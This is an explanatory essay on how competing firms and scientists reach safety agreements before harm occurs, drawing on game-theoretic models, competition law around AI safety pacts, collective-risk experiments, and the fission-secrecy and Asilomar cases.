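Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. Membership was clearly defined, the rules suited local conditions, and most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. Monitors answered to the members, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and members could settle disputes cheaply. Governments left the members free to organise. Large systems had smaller groups nested inside them.

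Most of these features reduce some part of the coordination cost, but Ostrom's evidence may not apply to safety agreements. She deliberately excluded cases in which the users could seriously harm outsiders, as well as groups that could form a cartel. The fishers of Alanya could see when someone broke the rules, and were harmed by it themselves. When a breach harms outsiders instead, they may not find out about it until they are hurt.

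### Five factors that favour cooperation

A firm deciding whether to keep to a safety agreement has to guess what its rivals will do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse this choice for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They call a company cooperative if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, even if it competes in other ways.

Let p be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will cooperate. The company receives a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. It should cooperate when

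pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Each of the five factors changes one term:

| Factor | Change | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies publish what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Unsafe rivals cannot enter the market |
| Low advantage | c falls | Precautions become cheaper, or breaches bring fines |
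| Shared downside | d falls | Accidents damage trust in the whole industry |

Suppose a is 10, b is −4, c is 8 and d is 0. The company cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two-thirds. If b rises to −1, a chance above one-third is enough. But if c rises to 12, the company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so it will cooperate only if a penalty or something else changes its incentives.

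OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a companion post, uses lead solder to illustrate low exposure. Electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the European Union. A firm that switched had little to fear from a rival that kept using lead, because the rival could not sell there. Cooperation is much easier when outsiders cannot undercut members, but in this case a law kept the outsiders out of the market.

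The standard for USB connectors, the post's example of low advantage, comes closer to enforcing itself, because a manufacturer that departs from it makes a product that won't fit most devices. Few safety measures enforce themselves this way. For example, a home battery without a cut-off switch works just as well as one with a switch until the battery overheats.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. Real companies can invest a little or a lot in safety, may not know whether a rival is keeping its word, and may cut corners without realising it. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. The argument applies to markets in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The paper cites research suggesting that late entrants often do better, and if that is true of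 AI, companies have less reason to rush.

Shared reputation is an important reason that one firm's accident can hurt every firm in an industry. A firm that would suffer from its rivals' accidents has a reason to show them how to test their products, warn them about near misses and report those that break the group's agreements. The group can then spend less on inspectors and penalties to enforce those agreements.

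But shared reputation also creates some of the need for agreement. In the ten-firm industry, each safeguard saves 20 in total because an accident hurts all ten firms. If the firm that had the accident bore the whole loss, it would pay 8 to avoid that loss without needing its rivals' help. If customers responded to an accident by switching to other firms, those firms would even profit. How far the damage spreads in practice is an empirical question.

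### Standards imposed by large customers

Suppliers don't need to agree with one another if their customers can impose a standard on them. An anchor firm is a large buyer or seller whose demands others in the supply chain must meet. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) traces this power to suppliers' costs. A supplier with an expensive factory and thin profit margins needs a steady flow of orders. A supermarket chain that drops such a supplier suffers some inconvenience, but the supplier may go out of business. Separate facilities for strict and lenient customers are also expensive, so the supplier often applies the strict standard to everything it makes.

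Not all the anchor firms have to insist on a standard. Once enough of them do, the other buyers place too few orders to keep even one non-compliant supplier in business. For example, if a factory needs a fifth of the market's orders to cover its costs, buyers with more than four-fifths of the market can set the standard for everyone.

Tuna is the simplest of Maurer's six cases. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, worked out a dolphin-safe standard with the environmental group Earth Island and announced it would buy only tuna that met the standard. Its two main American competitors followed almost immediately, and together the three companies sold 84 per cent of the canned tuna in the United States. By 2007 fishing killed about 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000. The US government also applied diplomatic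 pressure and passed a law, but Maurer thinks these had relatively little effect.

The method worked less well for timber. Home Depot and other home improvement chains favoured wood from certified forests, but house builders, a more competitive industry, kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price. Private standards covered only about a tenth of the world's forests.

Anchor firms have a better reason to enforce a standard than a group of rivals does. They gain nothing when a supplier cheats, and they may lose customers if the public finds out. According to Maurer, they seldom charge more for compliant products and mostly use the standard to win or defend market share. This incentive works only if consumers know and care about the harm.

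That is a serious limitation when the goal is to act before harm occurs. StarKist acted after fishermen had killed many dolphins, and European supermarkets tightened their food standards after the mad cow disease scandals. Maurer's cases are also among the best studied, and all include a large firm, so they cannot show how often anchor firms try to impose a standard and fail.

One of the six, artificial DNA, does concern a harm that had not yet occurred. Manufacturers feared that terrorists might order the DNA of a dangerous virus, so they agreed to screen orders, despite a competing proposal for cheaper checks. Maurer argues that this kind of danger gives anchor firms extra power. A terrorist needs to succeed only once, so a supplier runs the risk as soon as it enters the market, however little it sells. The risk acts like another fixed cost, which makes suppliers even more dependent on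 large orders.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A government can require all firms to adopt the safeguard, which spares them the cost of reaching an agreement. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak requirement can make a product less safe than no requirement. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Each can pay to improve safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The free-riding in the model is between the developer and the specialist it supplies, not between rivals.

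In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two firms split equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already achieves. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.4 with or without its help, so it stops contributing. The specialist does only the minimum, and safety falls to 0.4. The developer's net gain from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, because it gets half of the smaller revenue without paying anything. The model's formulas imply the same result for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5.

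A stronger rule that binds both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's net gain from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the developer had invested its share in safety. The rule makes the promise binding, which saves the firms the cost of enforcing it themselves.

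In the model, each firm can predict how the other will respond, penalties are strict, and customers pay for safety. The model does not include competing developers or external harm. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. If the market did not reward safety, the firms would start with no investment in it, so a rule could not make things worse. A rule that binds only the developer does not backfire in the model. These results suggest that whether a rule backfires can depend on which firms it binds and how strict it is, but Laufer and colleagues did not test this on real companies.

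### How competition law limits safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the firms' reasons.

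The legal risk depends on what the firms agree to do. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development is the riskiest form of safety cooperation, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

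The features that make an agreement between firms effective also increase its legal risk. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement, but companies that promise to pause together, inspect one another and punish defectors create evidence of one. During the Great Depression, for example, clothing manufacturers set up a private system to punish shops that broke their code of business ethics. According to Maurer, the Supreme Court condemned such "extra-judicial tribunals" in 1941.

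In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their AI products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the complaint cites this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, even asking for permission could be risky. The plaintiffs want damages of three times their losses. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or government agencies for regulation.

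*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sets out several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment could allow temporary output restrictions tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats.

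Other remedies would not need a new law. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what a replacement should cover (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026).

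A general antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). When the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts, most opposed an exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One of them, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition.

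Maurer thinks judges should normally accept a standard that sets a neutral goal, such as fewer dolphin deaths, and lets each firm decide how to meet it. They should be more suspicious of one that requires a technology that favours some firms, or fees that push up prices. This test would protect many safety standards, but a joint pause would probably still need a change in the law. If Congress required the pause, the legal problem would largely disappear, since firms that obey a law are not conspiring.

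### Conditions to test

These theories imply five conditions that make an agreement before harm more likely. Evidence from real industries could contradict each of them.

- There are few firms, or one is large enough to pay for the safeguard or impose it on others. Frequent early agreements among dozens of small firms would count against this.
- The efficiency gap is small. In the ten-firm industry, halving the price of the safeguard from 8 to 4 cuts the number of members needed from seven to five, and a price below 2 makes agreement unnecessary. If expensive safeguards spread by agreement as readily as cheap ones, the theory has left out something important.
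- Firms can check compliance cheaply. Agreements on visible equipment should last longer than agreements on private conduct, such as careful testing, unless outside inspectors can observe that conduct.
- Outsiders cannot take much business from members. Agreements should weaken when cheaper rivals enter the market, and hold up better when large customers or the law keep those rivals out.
- The firms or their customers bear much of the harm, directly or through shared reputation. If firms often pay for joint measures that protect only strangers, without pressure from governments or the public, they care about more than profit.

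## Laboratory experiments on preventing a shared loss

Researchers can test theories of cooperation by giving people real money and a loss that they can prevent only as a group.

### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player privately chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 after the last round, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it held less, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they had known from the start.

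Each player's fair share of the target is €20, or €2 a round, which leaves them with €20. A player who pays nothing keeps the full €40 if the other five make up the difference, so players are tempted to free-ride. But a player can pay at most €40, which isn't enough to reach the target alone, so a player whose partners pay nothing wastes any money they contribute.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average left to each player if nobody pays | Left to each player if all pay €20 | Groups that reached the target |
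|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the chance of loss was 10 per cent, missing the target made sense for players who only wanted money. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that a group playing this game earns most on average by paying nothing when the chance of loss is below one-half, and by paying exactly the target when it is above. The groups facing a 90 per cent chance are therefore the real test of whether people can prevent a shared loss. Reaching the target was worth five times as much to them as doing nothing, yet half of them failed. Most of those missed narrowly, so their players paid nearly the full amount and got no protection.

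More time and practice don't remove the problem. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people play one round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each player received 100 points a day, and each group needed to contribute 300 to reach the target. Groups succeeded 75 per cent of the time when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, but only 48 per cent when it was 60 per cent. Reaching the target was still better at 60 per cent, since it left each player with 50 points, while contributing nothing left an average of 40.

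### Not knowing how much prevention is enough

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they could lose and how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report experiments that made each amount uncertain in turn. Groups cooperated about as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be. This makes sense, because a loss that might be €10 or €20 is about as worrying as a certain loss of €15, and the same payment prevents it. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure how much they had to pay to be safe.

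The two economists then measured how much of this second kind of uncertainty a group can tolerate. For *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they recruited 500 students, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and had another €20 that could not be spent on chips. Each chip bought paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. The players proposed a group target, pledged an amount, and then chose once how many chips to buy. In one version of the game, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, the computer drew it at random, with an average of 150, after the players had bought their chips.

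Suppose the other nine players buy enough for the group to be safe if the tenth does too. By skipping one €1 chip, the tenth player saves €0.95, because the chip would have returned €0.05. If the threshold is known, skipping the chip causes the €15 loss for certain. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, skipping one chip raises the chance of the loss by only 1/w. The player therefore gains by buying the chip only when

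15/w ≥ 0.95

which means a range of no more than 15.8 chips. With a range of ten, skipping a chip costs the player an average of €1.50. With a range of twenty it costs €0.75, less than the saving, even though it costs the ten players €7.50 between them.

| Threshold | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
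| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. All the groups in the next two versions suffered the loss, and only one of the ten in the widest version had any chance of escaping, about 7 per cent. A group facing the 140 to 160 range could have guaranteed avoiding the loss by buying 160 chips. If the players had bought them in equal shares, each would have gone home with €32, compared with €20 if they had all bought only the cheap chips.

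An industry rarely knows how much prevention is enough. If each firm that takes care makes accidents only a little less likely, no single firm's contribution decides the outcome. Each firm then has the same reason to hold back as a player who knows only that the amount needed lies within a wide range. The ten firms in the earlier example were in this position.

### Warnings and communication

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether getting better information partway through a game helps groups avoid a shared loss. In groups of six, 240 people played a ten-round game much like Milinski's. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others initially knew only that it lay between $0 and $240,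 and before the sixth round some of them received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

There were only ten groups in each row, so the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. The precise warning did clearly raise what players paid in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. Similarly, a near miss in a real industry may be more likely to produce joint action if firms can learn from it how much precaution they need, and not only that the danger is real.

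Players also do better when they can communicate, even in a limited way. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had 351 Chinese students play with a 50 per cent chance of loss. Between rounds, members of some groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see one another's anonymous answers. The share of groups that reached the target rose from just over 50 per cent to over 90 per cent in groups of three, from above 30 to 60 per cent in groups of seven, and from about 10 to 20 per cent in groups of eleven. The last increase is roughly one extra group, since only eight groups of eleven played under each condition. But Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries.

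Groups that couldn't communicate tended to give up once they fell behind, while groups that could communicate kept paying and, if they failed, usually fell short by a small amount. The advantage of small groups also fits the theory that a few firms can agree more easily than many.

Part of the effect may come from learning what others approve of. Szekely and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay under different assumptions about the rest of their group. People offered an average of 34 points if most of the others would pay less than the fair share of 50 and saw nothing wrong with that. They offered 44 if most would pay at least 50 but did not think anyone ought to, and 49 if most thought people ought to pay 50 but would not do so themselves. Believing that others thought people ought to pay therefore raised offers more than believing that others would pay. On the last day,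 participants had one chance to punish others, and they punished low contributors much more heavily than those who had paid their share. The game was over by then, so this is evidence that people are willing to punish, but it does not show whether punishment makes a group more successful.

### Racing for a prize

None of these games rewards the player who finishes first, although a market for a new technology might. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to act as rival technology companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe to move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, or half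 of it in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who had always done so.

These rules make it very tempting to take a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who chooses Unsafe once will beat a rival who is always safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that one choice brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But if both players respond by choosing Unsafe every time, neither gains an advantage and both face a much greater risk. At the highest risk level, each would earn about 14p on average, compared with £1.18 if both had always been safe.

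The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time both when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90 per cent. When the maximum was 10 per cent, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and 67 of its 97 participants were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60 per cent version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

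The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after allowing for the player's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm the patterns. If the first one holds up, a firm's caution may depend more on its trust in its rivals than on the size of the danger, at least once the danger is fairly large.

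In this race, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas a serious accident at one AI company could harm all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a race with a shared danger in a mathematical model. With illustrative figures, three racing companies get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule limiting research would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one company achieves much less. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and an experiment that combined a prize with a shared loss could test whether people behave as the model predicts.

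### From students to firms

*Testing the Waters* (2018) compares the choices of nearly all the students at one university with those of a representative sample of Americans and a group of online workers. The students' behaviour set bounds on that of the other groups, and the relationships between different behaviours were largely the same in all three. This gives some reason to expect that a change that helps students cooperate will also help other people, even if the success rates differ. But none of the groups consisted of managers making decisions for a company.

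Language models are a poor substitute for people in these experiments. Huynh and colleagues had five of them play the collective-risk game, and four paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk and they could only lose money by paying.

The experiments are most useful as a warning against optimism. Milinski's highest-risk groups often failed even though all their members would have gained by succeeding. Industries may fail more or less often than these groups did, because firms differ from groups of students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder.

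Firms can turn a pledge into a contract, though competition law may forbid it. A contract could matter a great deal, because many of Barrett and Dannenberg's players broke their pledges. Firms also deal with one another for years, which gives them more time to retaliate than players have in a single game.

Most of the games give every player the same money and the same potential loss. Olson expected inequality to help when one member has enough at stake to pay alone, but it can also make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once the players could choose freely, the three who had paid nothing, and so were richer, still paid much less than the other three. Groups were far more likely to succeed if the players could tell one another what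 they intended to pay.

The players in these games face no threat of regulation, so the experiments could understate how often industries cooperate. They could also overstate it, because the whole loss falls on the players and none on outsiders. The researchers also tell players that the danger exists and usually how likely it is, while firms in a new industry may still be arguing about both.

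## Agreements made before any accident: nuclear physics, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

In rare cases, scientists and companies have agreed on precautions while still arguing about whether a danger existed. The best-known cases involve scientists rather than rival firms.

### A search for cases

Jia Yuan Loke looked for examples during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and published the results in 2021 as *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. He gathered 20 leads and spent an hour or two on each. He scored every lead 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether companies or academics led the effort with little government involvement, whether it addressed external harm, and whether it concerned a technology. External harm counted half as much as the other two.

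Seven possible cases seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and Loke found enough information to analyse six. The two he judged most successful were a campaign by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to withhold papers on nuclear fission, and the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists set rules for genetic engineering. The other four were efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, companies that make DNA to order, and nanotechnology companies.

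Loke proposes that such efforts are more likely when people can easily picture the risk, the field is small, and government looks likely to step in if nobody else acts. Loke's other two factors are support from respected scientists and support from gatekeepers, such as journals or anchor firms.

He admits that his ratings are highly subjective and that he is not a historian. Six cases, most of them from biology, are too few to show how much each factor matters. He looked for distinct efforts, so he probably missed industries that changed gradually. The agreements he calls "successful" may not have prevented any harm, since everyone can keep to an agreement that has no effect.

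### The physicists' secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard fled Nazi Germany for England in 1933. He soon realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, and each of those could do the same, the result would be an enormously powerful chain reaction. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

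In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled, in a passage Weart quotes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Most of their colleagues were closer to Fermi's view. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens conclude in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that nuclear physicists thought a weapon was too distant to consider carefully, and expected the next generation to build it if anyone did.

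By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem just possible. While the physicists were finishing their papers, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still wanted to publish, but he agreed to a delay after Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date would prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Scientists could therefore delay publication without losing credit to a rival. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted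 that the plan would work but went along with it.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Only his group and Columbia's were then doing this kind of experiment, so the agreement failed even though it depended mainly on two laboratories. Joliot believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons to refuse. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter and had not mentioned secrecy. The French also needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power, and a mistaken news report led them to think the Americans had already announced the main result.

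In the terms Askell and colleagues use for AI companies, trust was low and exposure was high. On 22 April 1939, Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

### How the journals made secrecy work

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led more scientists to stop publishing on fission than Szilard's arguments had. Those in Britain, France and Germany stopped, but those in the neutral United States mostly continued. Szilard held back one of his own papers in February 1940. That spring Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made graphite, a form of carbon, a promising moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to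 keep the measurement secret, but he complied after the head of the group, George Pegram, made the same request.

Informal requests missed people who did not know that their work was sensitive. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission.

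Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, worked through the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to ask journal editors to send a committee any papers they had doubts about publishing. The committee circulated the papers among experts and advised whether to print them. Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original dates. *The Academy in World War II* (National Academies Press) records that 237 journals were cooperating within a year. The US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful in preventing publication.

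The committee made coordination much easier. Physicists no longer had to trust every rival laboratory to withhold its papers, because a paper could not appear unless an editor printed it. Breit's timing also helped, since the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Most participants expected the secrecy to be temporary. Wellerstein describes how responsibility for it passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. According to APS News (2024), the army wanted to release much of the withheld research in 1946. But a new law that year made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, argue that the secrecy system later cut off legitimate research and that officials used it to silence critics.

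### Whether secrecy slowed the German programme

Weart suggested that keeping Fermi's carbon figure secret might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German programme came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, also treats Bothe's result as a damaging error. If so, Fermi's figure could have alerted the Germans to it.

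Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the view that Bothe's error was decisive. In 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had predicted the value for carbon that Fermi measured in 1940. Germany's main difficulty was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. By the corrected figures, the best German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the graphite Fermi used to achieve a chain reaction. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

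Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would have struggled to make it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". His efforts may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, when Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, they took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their own government harder.

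The case is therefore good evidence that competitors can agree to withhold information before anyone is hurt, but weak evidence that withholding it prevented harm. The aim was also narrow, since Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany while urging the American government to support fission research.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into live *E. coli*, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg abandoned the plan after discussing the hazards with colleagues. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports that this decision became well known.

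Berg had acted alone, but a new method soon made such experiments much easier for everyone. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recalled that "the simple scenarios that you could write down on paper" had frightened the group enough that it wanted some experiments stopped. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Some scientists disagreed with the request, but according to Grace all of them complied.

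The pause gave scientists time to organise the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which about 140 of them attended, along with a few lawyers and journalists. The organisers' published statement matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
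| Moderate | Gloves, filters, and lower air pressure so that air flows into the room |
| High | Air locks, showers and changes of clothes, and treatment of air and waste |

The statement also recommended biological barriers, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. It advised postponing a few experiments, including some with the genes of very dangerous microbes, whatever precautions were taken. This may be why Grace writes that the conference ended the moratorium, while Aidinoff and Kaiser write that it recommended a temporary extension. Three eminent biologists voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind.

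In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that drew heavily on the Asilomar recommendations. The rules bound only scientists funded by the NIH, but Grace reports that others followed them voluntarily. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as scientists learned more, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

### Whether Asilomar prevented anything

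Scientists now think most of the feared accidents were much less likely than they seemed in 1974. Mutant organisms had usually proved weak, and scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. Laboratories worldwide have used recombinant DNA for decades under looser rules without causing a known epidemic. If the original precautions had been preventing a disaster, some sign of it would probably have appeared after they were relaxed.

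In hindsight, the moratorium may have been a response to a false alarm, but it caused fairly little disruption. Only seven months passed between the letter and the conference. The scientists stopped a limited set of experiments while they gathered information, and they wrote rules that the NIH could loosen, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. There were also benefits even if the original fear was mistaken. Safety habits had been poor as newcomers from other fields entered the laboratories, and Berg later counted better physical precautions among the most important results.

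Critics object to who chose the precautions more than to the precautions themselves. The organisers of the Asilomar conference excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. Berg has credited the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) counters that this focus let the people developing the technology decide which questions mattered and left the public to accept the answers. According to Loke, avoiding outside regulation was also a large part of the motive.

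The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved residents in setting its own rules for recombinant DNA research. Its mayor called a public hearing on the evening that officials announced the NIH rules. A board that included residents without scientific training then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, while the city council threatened a complete ban. The board recommended site inspections and a local safety committee, which went beyond the federal rules, and the council unanimously adopted an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the ordinance part of the credit, because it made the rules clear and built public trust. Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the stricter rules evidently did not drive them away.

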